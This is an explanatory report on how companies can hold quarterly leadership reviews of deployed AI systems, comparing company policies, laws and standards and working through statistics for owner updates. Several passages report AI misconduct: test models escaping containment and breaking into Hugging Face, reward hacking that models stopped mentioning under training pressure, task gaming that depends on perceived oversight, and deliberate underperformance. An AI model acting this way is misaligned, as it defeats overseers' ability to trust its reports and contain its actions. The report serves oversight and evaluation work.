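# Quarterly AI system reviews by senior leadership: format, purpose and limits

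## What a quarterly review of AI systems is

A quarterly review of AI systems is a company meeting, held about every three months, at which senior leaders hear an update of a few minutes on each AI system the company uses. One person is responsible for each system and reports what the latest tests found, what has gone wrong since the last meeting, and what has changed. The review is a routine management meeting, like a budget or sales review, and a company can hold one whether it builds its own AI models or buys them from someone else.

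No AI company appears to have published a procedure under this name. The closest published practice comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out how Anthropic assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve. Its board also gets quarterly updates on any reports that the company may have broken the policy. Neither practice is a meeting where the owner of each system speaks in turn. Anthropic may well hold such meetings, but companies rarely publish their internal calendars. A description of the full cycle therefore has to combine steps from company policies, laws, standards and teaching material. Most of the evidence on whether such meetings work comes from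 government, hospitals and other industries.

### One cycle from start to finish

A quarterly review starts with a list of deployed systems. A deployed system is a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, in use by customers or the company's own staff. Systems that run on the same model are listed separately because they can differ in what they are able to do. For example, a chatbot that answers billing questions and an agent that edits the company's code may share a model, but only the agent can delete files.

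NIST, the US government's standards institute, recommends such an inventory in the playbook for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. A good inventory lets someone quickly look up when a model was last refreshed or how many models the company has deployed. NIST prefers that it cover every system, since a partial inventory may be less valuable than a full one, but treats high-risk systems as the minimum. It also recommends making a specific person or team responsible for maintaining the inventory. That seems wise, because leaders at the review won't know to ask about a system that is missing from it.

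Each system needs a system owner, a named person who is accountable for it. In *Responsible AI by Design*, a university lecture, Rudzicz (2025) says that if nobody can put one name next to a consequential decision, the organization has a governance process but no accountability. The owner need not be an engineer. In Rudzicz's example, the director of student success owns an assistant that answers students' questions. Jodi Daniels, a consultant writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also tells companies to appoint an owner, but lets the owner set the review schedule. With a quarterly review, the company sets one date for everyone, so an owner who is behind on testing can't quietly move it.

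Whoever runs the meeting sends out notice some weeks ahead. Published timetables are scarce, but *Module 5*, an unsigned training page on certification under ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for managing AI inside an organization), has the organizer book the meeting and request reports four weeks ahead, then compile the data two weeks ahead. The page is a weak authority, but a month is a plausible amount of time for this preparation.

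Most of that work is evaluation. An evaluation is a planned test of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Before launch, Rudzicz requires the student assistant to reach at least 85% factual accuracy, keep leaks of personal information to no more than 0.1%, and block at least 95% of hostile prompts. For a quarterly review, the owner would run the tests again on the live version, since the model, the instructions or the users may have changed.

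The time this takes varies a great deal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of dated safety goals, compares two ways to find jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounties needed weeks to months. An automated system needed 24 to 48 hours on the same questions, and it matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. An owner with a tool like that can start when the notice arrives, but one who depends on outside testers may have to start well before then.

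The owner then summarizes the results in an owner update of about a page, which covers evaluation results, incidents and changes since the last review. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, broke a rule or escaped a safeguard, or nearly did. Keeping the update to one page takes some discipline. Rudzicz's template for a "one-pager" on a system, for example, has eleven headings.

At the meeting, each owner speaks for a few minutes and the leaders ask questions. At five minutes a system, twenty systems take an hour and forty minutes, which fits within the two to three hours that *Module 5* sets aside. Sixty systems would take five hours. Few chief executives will attend a meeting that long, so a large company has to group similar systems together or discuss only the riskier ones in the meeting. Anthropic expects to group similar models for analysis in its Risk Reports.

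Anything the leaders want done goes into the notes as an action with a person's name and a due date. For example, a named person might have to rerun the leak test on the new version by May 14. The next review opens with those actions. Daniels remarks that assessments are only as good as the organization's response to them, and a list of overdue actions is about the easiest way to measure that response.

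### Who attends

A sensible group of attendees is the chief executive or a deputy, plus the heads of research, product, security, safety and legal. NIST's playbook recommends that senior leaders stay aware of AI risks, affirm how much risk the organization will accept, and take responsibility for managing it. It does not specify who should attend a review.

Senior leaders take part because fixing a misbehaving system can require research to retrain the model, product to withdraw a feature that customers like, and legal to judge whether a regulator must be told. Often, no one below the chief executive has authority over all of these departments. Anthropic makes a similar observation about its safety goals, many of which need people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines.

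### Systems that only the company's staff use

Some systems on an AI company's list never reach a customer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) uses the term "internal deployment" when a provider develops a model or system and makes it available for use within the provider itself. Companies may be tempted to leave these systems off the list because no customer can complain about them.

There is good reason to include AI systems that are used only inside the company, because outsiders cannot report problems with them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a product in public use generates outside signals, such as user reports, researchers' analyses and press coverage, while internal deployment generates none. The paper focuses on regulators, who cannot work out for themselves what a company is running, but the company's own leaders lose those signals too.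 A head of product may learn about a faulty chatbot from the newspaper, but not about a faulty research agent that outsiders have never seen.

Internal systems can also have wider effects. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define internally deployed models as those that do AI research, generate training data, evaluate other models or maintain core infrastructure. If such a model were compromised or pursued goals its makers did not intend, it could skew safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison its successors' training data. A model still counts if customers can also use it, which is another argument for listing systems rather than models. They also note that California's SB 53 already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use,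 so some companies have to gather part of the material for a review every quarter.

Internal use can also reveal faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model trained for long-running tasks, then paused access after observing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new evaluations and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action. None of this could sensibly have waited for the end of a quarter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) goes further and urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. A quarterly review cannot meet that demand for a new system because it can only keep track of systems that staff are already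 using.

The list could be shorter, since companies may try out many models internally and a page on each would make every quarterly review long. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every public model, but only those internal models that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks, of certain kinds, than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, that includes any internal model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. This threshold suits a long public document but is more awkward for an internal meeting, because someone must assess a system before leaving it out. Giving each minor tool a single line would avoid this problem and add little to the review. Leaving systems out is also probably becoming riskier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement from August 2026, warns that the risks of developing and testing models internally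 grow as the models become more capable.

### What the meeting is for

The review lets leaders learn what is running and how it behaves, and gives owners a deadline for running their evaluations. The deadline makes the review a forcing function, a fixed obligation that gets people to do work they would otherwise put off. Anthropic uses the same phrase for its dated public goals, explaining that such work is hard to prioritize and fund, partly because it can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

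A review can serve one of the two purposes without serving the other. If an owner reruns a neglected test the week before the meeting, finds a fault and fixes it, the review has already been worthwhile, even if the leaders ignore the discussion. Conversely, the leaders may have a lively discussion of six-month-old numbers and leave feeling well informed about a version of the system that the company has since replaced.

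### How it differs from gates, incident response, audits and boards

Four other practices involve many of the same people and documents as a quarterly review, and it is easy to assume that one serves the purpose of another.

| Practice | What starts it | Who decides | What happens if the company skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly review | The calendar | Leaders can order follow-up work, but nothing forces a decision | Systems keep running, and old evaluations get older |
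| Release gate | A system is ready to launch, or to reach more users | A person or committee with authority to say no | The launch waits, or the system goes out without approval |
| Incident response | An incident | Responders named in advance, then more senior people if it is serious | The harm continues or spreads |
| Internal audit | An audit plan, or a special request | Auditors decide what they find; managers decide how to fix it | Nobody checks the owners' claims against the records |
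| Board oversight | The board's calendar, or a matter that management must bring to it | The directors | Nobody above the chief executive examines the risks |

Cancelling a quarterly review has no immediate effect on how AI systems run, so somebody has to make a point of holding it on schedule. Most other checks are harder to skip unnoticed. For example, if a launch needs a signature and nobody signs, the product team will call within the hour.

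A release gate is a decision point that a system cannot pass until someone with authority approves it. Companies can also put similar gates earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains one of its most advanced models by rewarding it for success. In practice, gates can allow exceptions. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of past safety targets, includes one in force until October 2026 that let the Responsible Scaling Officer allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete, provided that the audit and a second approval followed within a reasonable period. The target stated that the officer would usually allow this. A quarterly review is a natural place to notice temporary permissions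 that have lasted for months.

Incident response happens on a much shorter timescale than a quarterly review. A serious incident can also trigger an unscheduled, or off-cycle, review. Daniels's triggers for an unscheduled assessment include breaches, strange outputs, poor user feedback and model updates.

Internal auditors check claims that leaders at a quarterly review mostly accept on the owner's word. Rudzicz would have auditors try to reproduce an evaluation and find out whether the team has rehearsed switching back to an earlier version in the last six months. Audits can also be quarterly; *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists annual, quarterly and continuous auditing among the options. A board is less closely involved than the leaders at a review. Anthropic's directors hear promptly about a reported breach of its policy only if an investigation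 substantiates it and it involves a material safety risk. Otherwise they get the quarterly summary.

Rudzicz gives an example that involves several of these practices. A team piloting a hiring tool finds that its results skew by gender. The owner pauses deployment, records the decision and approves a fix. A risk committee examines the evidence, ensures that more testing is done and sets a date for re-evaluation, and internal audit adds the matter to its next round. A quarterly review would contribute little that week, but it becomes useful a few months later, when the tool is back in service and the chief executive can ask the owner whether the skew has returned.

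## Recurring reviews in company policies, laws and standards

AI developers, lawmakers and standards bodies have all written rules that require periodic reports on AI, but there is no single rule that a company can copy to set up a quarterly review. Few of the rules specify all the useful details: how often the report comes, who prepares it, who receives it, and what the recipient may do about it. Recipients often have little power under rules that set a firm date, while people who could stop a release are often promised only "regular" reports.

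### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the most detailed timetable. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, is the newest listed on Anthropic's web page for the policy, last updated on December 2.

The main recurring document is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. When the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, they also make the final decision on any model development or deployment plans that depend on it. They send the report, their decisions and the colleagues' criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of the company's directors. At least 200 employees also receive the full text, which gives people who know the models a chance to object.

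Each report must cover past events as well as the current situation. Anthropic must explain noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, including temporary lapses, and acknowledge any goals it missed on its public safety roadmap. It must also discuss whether its decisions to start using certain new models internally between reports still look reasonable. A system owner could answer nearly the same questions at a quarterly review.

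The reports are much too long for a meeting. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has more than sixty pages on a single threat, models acting on goals their makers did not intend. The first Risk Report came out in February, so Anthropic seems to be using the full six months it allows itself between reports.

Since July, a report may describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that authors would not have to add very recent developments at short notice. If the next report comes six months later, readers may by then be relying on a description seven months old. A quarterly review needs a cut-off date for the same reason, but a month would be a third of the quarter. A week is probably enough for a one-page update.

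Only the board's update on suspected breaches of the policy has a fixed three-month interval. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the update includes reports that turned out to be unfounded. The policy does not specify what the board should do in response. The update covers whether people followed the policy, not how the models behaved, so it could be empty even if a model misbehaved in several new ways, as long as nobody suspected a breach.

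The Trust's briefings are closer in subject to a quarterly review, since they cover model training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. Anthropic made them a formal requirement in April 2026, when it also authorized the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report. It promises the briefings "regularly" but sets no interval.

Anthropic's non-binding list of security plans from October 2024 included an Executive Risk Council, which would oversee the company's security programs and periodically review whether they met its obligations. Anthropic did not specify how often these reviews would happen, and they would cover the security program as a whole.

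### OpenAI

OpenAI gives its directors clearer power over releases than Anthropic's policy gives its board, but sets a looser timetable for reviews. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of its nonprofit foundation's board. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised the committee and the board regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on monitoring after release. The committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns.

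OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its main published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Under the April 2025 version, the committee can require reports and information from management as necessary, and the board can reverse management's decisions. The framework sets no fixed interval for any of this, so "regular" reports could arrive every week or twice a year.

The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion from a company under nonprofit control, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions. This testimony concerns models awaiting release, so it provides very little evidence about what the committee hears once a system has been in use for a year.

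In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders do not know whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they required it to publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission. The campaign wants that report to explain how the committee learned of each incident. A fixed reporting date would not guarantee that the committee heard in time, but people could at least ask what that quarter's report contained.

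For models that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to testing its security controls regularly and reporting the results to its leaders. This resembles one item in an owner update, but it covers only security controls and has no set interval.

OpenAI also promises to review the framework itself at least once a year and "potentially" update it. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that the text was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's new structure. OpenAI could have reviewed the text on time and left it unchanged, but outsiders can't distinguish such a review from one that never took place. By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face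 breach*).

OpenAI's dates are firmer where the law is involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and EU requirements. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the Model Report for its most capable models, a document that records its assessment of severe risks and its safeguards. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

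- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's Code of Practice

The one-month exception may often apply to a company that releases models frequently. The exception for unchanged capabilities would also be a poor fit for a quarterly review, because a system can become riskier when someone gives an unchanged model new tools. OpenAI separately promises an update if new uses or integrations materially increase the risk.

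At least once every twelve months, OpenAI also assesses whether this framework is still adequate. It presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for its models in the EU.

Anthropic similarly separates law from policy, using a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic can change a time interval in the voluntary policy with its board's approval, but a large developer that breaks the framework it published under Californian law risks a penalty.

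### Other AI developers

Most developers' policies tie evaluations to stages in a model's life. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, compares twelve published policies as they stood in December 2025. All twelve include some form of accountability, such as oversight by a board or an outside party. Nine address when or how often to evaluate, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment. These nine are the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon.

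A model passes through most of those stages once. "After deployment" could last for years, and without an interval it is hard to tell whether a test is late. Naver, a South Korean internet company, set an interval in its 2024 framework, which calls for evaluating its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their capabilities jump. A working group decides which matters go to the board. Of the company rules described here, Naver's have the evaluation schedule closest to that of a quarterly review.

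Amazon's 2025 framework instead has the team that runs the evaluations report to senior leaders, including the head of the development team and the chief security officer, when a model crosses a critical capability threshold. Reporting only then saves time when results are good, but leaders who hear nothing can't tell whether the model passed its tests or nobody ran them. A quarterly review requires the owner to report in both cases.

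### California

California's SB 53 comes closest to a legal duty of quarterly reporting. It applies to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train the models that require the most computation. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

The statute sets the interval at three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing to the office. Charnock and colleagues are therefore right about the default when they call these quarterly summaries, but a developer could lawfully choose a longer interval if it is reasonable. The summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. They therefore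 leave out most of what goes wrong with AI systems, such as an internal tool that keeps sending staff the wrong payroll data.

The Office of Emergency Services can read the summaries, but SB 53 does not empower it to order a developer to change a model or stop using it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties if a developer fails to meet its duties under the law. The reporting duty does not require the chief executive to read the summary before it is sent, so a compliance team could prepare and send it every quarter without senior leaders learning much. Adding the same summary to the agenda of a quarterly review would take almost no extra work.

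### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to updating the Model Reports on their most capable models at least every six months and sending them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The exceptions to this six-month requirement are the ones OpenAI relies on. Serious incidents and major changes can require an earlier update.

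The Commission has far more power than California's emergency office. Under the AI Act, it can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. A company will therefore presumably have lawyers review its Model Report closely. That is a good reason to keep the report separate from the owner update, in which the company wants people to admit problems early and plainly.

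The Code also asks signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing severe risks inside the company. For EU purposes, OpenAI gives this job to the board of OpenAI Ireland. Its framework does not state how often that board must hear about the models.

### ISO and NIST

Any organization, including one that buys all its AI from other companies, can use the two main standards. Clause 9.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to review the organization's AI management system "at planned intervals". The organization chooses the interval, so a yearly review would satisfy the wording.

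An "AI management system" is an organization's policies, roles and procedures for handling AI, not an individual product such as a chatbot. Leaders could therefore hold a proper clause 9.3 review, conclude that the procedures work well, and never discuss any particular chatbot. The clause requires management to consider what happened to the actions from earlier reviews, what has changed inside and outside the organization, and what monitoring and audits have found. Management must then decide on improvements and keep a record. A quarterly review could usefully follow the same agenda for each deployed system.

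Under Govern 1.5 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, an organization should plan ongoing monitoring and periodic review of its risk management process and the outcomes, define who is responsible, and decide how often to hold the review. NIST leaves the frequency open because the framework is meant for organizations of every kind, from a school with one tutoring program to a bank with three hundred models. A company therefore can't cite Govern 1.5 as a reason to meet every three months in particular.

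### The rules side by side

| Rule | Interval | Who reports to whom | What the receiver may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months | Internal experts to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Trust | The two executives approve it and decide on development and deployment plans |
| Anthropic: possible breaches of policy | Every 3 months | The company to its board | Not specified |
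| Anthropic: Trust briefings | "Regularly" | The company to the Trust | Request an external review of a Risk Report |
| OpenAI: safety reports to directors | "Regular" | Company leaders to the Safety and Security Committee and the board | Require more information, delay a release |
| OpenAI: framework assessment | At least every 12 months | The company to the committee and OpenAI Ireland's board, if changes are material | Oversee the changes |
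| Naver: evaluations | Every 3 months, or sooner after a jump in capabilities | A working group to the board, for matters it selects | Make the final decision |
| Amazon: threshold reports | When a model crosses a threshold | The evaluation team to senior leaders | Review the planned safeguards |
| SB 53: internal-use summaries | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Large developers to California's Office of Emergency Services | Read them; the attorney general can seek penalties for violations |
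| EU Code: Model Report updates | At least every 6 months, with exceptions | Signatories to the AI Office | Demand information, evaluate the model, require changes or withdrawal |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 9.3 | "Planned intervals" | The organization to its top management | Order improvements |
| NIST, Govern 1.5 | The organization decides | The organization decides | The organization decides |

Three-month intervals recur in this field, but they are hardly a norm. Anthropic's board updates and Naver's evaluations use them, and SB 53 makes three months the default. More demanding documents tend to have longer intervals, and in 2024 Anthropic moved its full evaluations from every three months to every six. A quarterly review can reasonably be more frequent than a Risk Report because it takes much less work to write.

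A bigger difference is what the rules cover. Most cover a model or the company's whole program for managing risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports analyze models, and clause 9.3 is about the management system. Naver's rule comes closest to covering individual systems, but it applies only to the most capable ones. None of the rules calls for the owner of every deployed system to account for it to senior leaders in person.

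The developers' rules also concentrate on severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. This makes sense for documents that regulators and the public will read, since those harms could fall on anyone. A company's leaders also need to know about more ordinary problems that no safety framework would classify as severe risks, such as a customer service agent that has started promising refunds the company does not offer.

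Companies that only buy AI have even fewer options. Anthropic's policy applies only to Anthropic, SB 53's summaries come from large developers, and the Code's Model Reports come from companies that put general-purpose models on the market. An insurer that runs forty systems on other companies' models is left with ISO and NIST, which let it choose its own review interval. If its leaders want quarterly reports on all forty systems, they will have to set that requirement themselves.

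## What the owner's short update says and leaves out

An owner's update can mislead even when every line in it is true. For example, a failure rate can rise by chance, and an incident count can fall because fewer people are looking for incidents.

There is little settled guidance on how to write the owner's short update. In January 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft guide to automated tests of language models. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports, but describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The draft is mainly for technical staff, so an owner still has to decide what to show a chief executive.

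In this invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent that answers customers' questions about orders and can refund up to $50 without approval. Each quarter, the agent's owner tests it on 500 new cases, such as a customer who demands a refund for a coat he never sent back.

### Evaluation results

"The agent passed 96.8% of its tests" is of little use to leaders unless they also know which tests the owner ran, on which version of the agent, what score the company had set as the minimum, and how the agent did last quarter.

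A test's name may not identify what it measured. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces a score of 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on the advanced part of one benchmark in the MATH family. The paper also audits about 102,000 published results. In that audit, 96.5% of the combinations of model and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results diverged by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. A company's internal records may be better, but if the owner doesn't know last quarter's settings, a new score could reflect a change in the agent or the test.

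The test settings should also match those of the live system. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier scores. A lower temperature changes the model's behavior, so the owner would no longer be testing the agent that customers use.

The company should set its threshold before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, an owner who sees a 3.2% failure rate can decide that 4% was always acceptable. *Measure*, part of NIST's playbook, recommends defining acceptable limits and what to do when a system exceeds them. It also recommends recording which measures the organization considered but did not use, and which risks it did not measure and why. The update should list the unmeasured risks on a separate line, because a leader who sees three good results may assume that the owner tested everything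 important.

An average can hide a bad result for one group. For example, if 16 of the agent's 500 cases fail, the failures could be 9 of the 450 English cases (2%) and 7 of the 50 Spanish ones (14%). NIST suggests breaking results down by group and looking for pockets of failure that could be costly. A one-page update can't cover every group, but it can include the one with the worst result.

A company that buys its AI may have no results to report. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a law school that nearly licensed an AI platform under terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The restriction was removed only after last-minute negotiations. A system owner should look for such a clause before the company signs, because the clause would leave the first part of every update blank.

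### Has the agent become worse?

Last quarter, 10 of the agent's 500 cases failed (2.0%). This quarter, 16 of 500 failed (3.2%). A typical slide would show a red arrow and perhaps the words "failures up 60%".

The owner used a different sample of cases each time, so some of the difference may be luck. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from one sample to another. With p₁ and p₂ for the two failure rates and n for the number of cases each quarter, the standard error of the difference is:

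SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

SE = √[(0.020 × 0.980)/500 + (0.032 × 0.968)/500] ≈ 0.0101

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × SE = 0.012 ± 0.0197

The range for the change in failure rate is about −0.8 to +3.2 percentage points. A red arrow overstates the evidence, because the agent may have improved slightly or its failure rate may have more than doubled.

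This formula relies on an approximation that works badly for small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate. The choice makes little difference here, as combining the Wilson intervals for the two quarters gives −0.8 to +3.3.

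Published comparisons often omit this step. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed a public ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. A quarterly review also involves many comparisons. If twenty owners each compare five results with last quarter's, about five of the hundred comparisons would look significant even if no system had changed.

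An owner should not treat "not significant" as good news, however. A test of 500 cases is too small to detect most rises of this size. Miller gives a formula for the number of cases needed, which for two separate samples becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power). For that chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 3.2%, the owner needs about 2,750 cases each quarter. With 500 cases, the chance is about 22%. Grading 2,750 cases may take little effort if software can do it, but it takes about 92 hours if a person needs two minutes for each.

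The owner can often manage with fewer cases by running the old and new versions on the same new cases and counting those on which they differ. Suppose the new version fails all ten cases that the old version failed, plus six more. If the versions were equally good, six differences in the same direction would happen by chance only once in 32 times, which is fairly good evidence that the new one is worse. In this most favorable situation, about 650 cases would give 80% power. But if the two versions fail on entirely different cases, the interval is about as wide as before. The method also requires a working copy of the old version, which a buyer may lose when its supplier retires a model.

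The number of cases can be misleading. If the 500 cases are 50 situations each worded ten ways, they provide less information than 500 unrelated cases would. Miller shows how to correct for this, and on one reading test the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

Comparing results only with the previous quarter's can also hide a slow decline in performance. Suppose failures rise by five every quarter, from 10 to 30 over a year. None of the four quarterly increases would be statistically significant, but the increase over the whole year clearly would be. The update should therefore include the result at launch as well as the previous quarter's.

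Suppose the retailer's limit is a 3% failure rate. This quarter's 3.2% is over it, but the Wilson interval runs from 2.0% to 5.1%, so the true rate may be under the limit. Last quarter's 2.0% had an interval of 1.1% to 3.6%, so the agent hadn't clearly met the limit then either. The retailer has to decide in advance whether a score under 3% is enough or the whole interval must be under 3%. The stricter rule requires more test cases. An agent that scores 2.0% would need about 1,100 to pass.

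In the meeting, leaders need only the two counts, the interval and a sentence such as "we can't yet tell whether it has become worse," without the formulas. They should also ask what the failures were. Sixteen is few enough for the owner to read them all, and if the agent gave out a customer's home address in one of them, the company should fix that whatever the interval is.

### What it means to find no violations

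Suppose the retailer's staff also read 300 of the agent's conversations, picked at random, and find no privacy violations. There could still be many violations in the conversations they didn't read, even though "no violations found" sounds like a clean result.

If a fraction p of all conversations contain a violation, the chance that 300 random conversations contain none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

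(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n checks with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the agent had 400,000 conversations that quarter, up to about 4,000 of them could contain a violation. The standard error formula doesn't work here because, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, it gives an interval of zero width when a system gets every question right, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval gives an upper limit of about 1.3%, slightly higher than the rule of three because it is two-sided.

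The rule assumes that the readers notice every violation. If they notice only half, the upper limit doubles to about 2%. The rule also assumes random sampling, so conversations chosen because customers complained about them don't count toward the 300.

Strict thresholds need large tests for the same reason. The student assistant in Rudzicz's lecture is allowed to leak personal information in at most 0.1% of cases. To show with reasonable confidence that it meets this limit, its owner would need about 3,000 tests with no leaks. An owner who ran 200 tests and found no leaks has shown only that the rate is probably below 1.5%.

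### When the measure improves and the behavior does not

A larger test reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't help if the owner is measuring the wrong thing. In October 2026, Google published a case involving reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task through a shortcut that the task's designers did not intend. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search that text for signs of a shortcut.

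Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates what happens when training acts on this written reasoning. The result, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the training pressure caused the model to mention its hacks less.

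An owner who reported only how often the model discussed shortcuts would have announced a large improvement while the model was probably taking more shortcuts. The retailer could have a similar problem even if it does no model training. Suppose the owner searches conversations for the phrase "I'll make an exception", then edits the agent's instructions to discourage it. The agent may stop using the phrase but keep granting the same refunds. The owner would do better to check the refunds against the record of returned goods.

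Tests can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it expects someone to check its work. *why do models task game*, an August 2026 post on why models exploit flaws in their tasks, found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did so depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. If the retailer's test cases look artificial, the agent may be more careful with them than with real customers. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its section on chemical and biological risks.

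Even without any such effect, a test can become easier over time. Ho and colleagues note that models can score too well when test material has leaked into their training data, and that fixed benchmarks don't capture real conditions such as users' behavior. An owner who keeps rewriting the agent's instructions until it passes the same 500 cases creates a problem similar to the leak, which is a good reason to use new cases each quarter.

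The best check available to most owners is to grade a random sample of live conversations by the same rules as the test. If 3% of test cases fail but 8% of live conversations do, the test is missing something, and the owner should tell leaders about the gap. Grading live conversations takes more work because somebody has to decide what the agent should have done in each one.

### Incidents

The update should say how many incidents there were, how serious they were, how the company found each one, and which are still open. Leaders will look at the number first, but it is the hardest of these to interpret.

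A company can count only the incidents that someone notices:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed

Suppose the retailer's agent caused 40 incidents last quarter and the company noticed 10% of them, so the owner reported four. The company then installed a monitor that flags suspicious refunds. This quarter, the agent caused 30 incidents and the company noticed 30% of them, so the owner reports nine. The reported count has more than doubled even though the agent caused 25% fewer incidents. If a company cuts its monitoring budget, the reported count can fall even as incidents rise.

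Nobody knows the actual number of incidents, so the owner can't correct the count, but explaining how the company found the incidents it counted helps leaders interpret a change. If customers reported all four of last quarter's incidents, and the new monitor caught seven of this quarter's nine, better detection is a plausible explanation for the increase. If customers reported all nine and the monitoring hadn't changed, the agent has more likely gotten worse. Usage matters too, because twice as many incidents in twice as many conversations is the same rate.

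Leaders can make these numbers less reliable. If they criticize owners who report nine incidents and praise those who report none, owners will have a reason to look less carefully and to classify borderline events as ordinary errors. NIST recommends examining whether an organization's testing processes give people incentives to identify risks. At the review, a chief executive can do this by asking an owner who reported no incidents how the company would have noticed one.

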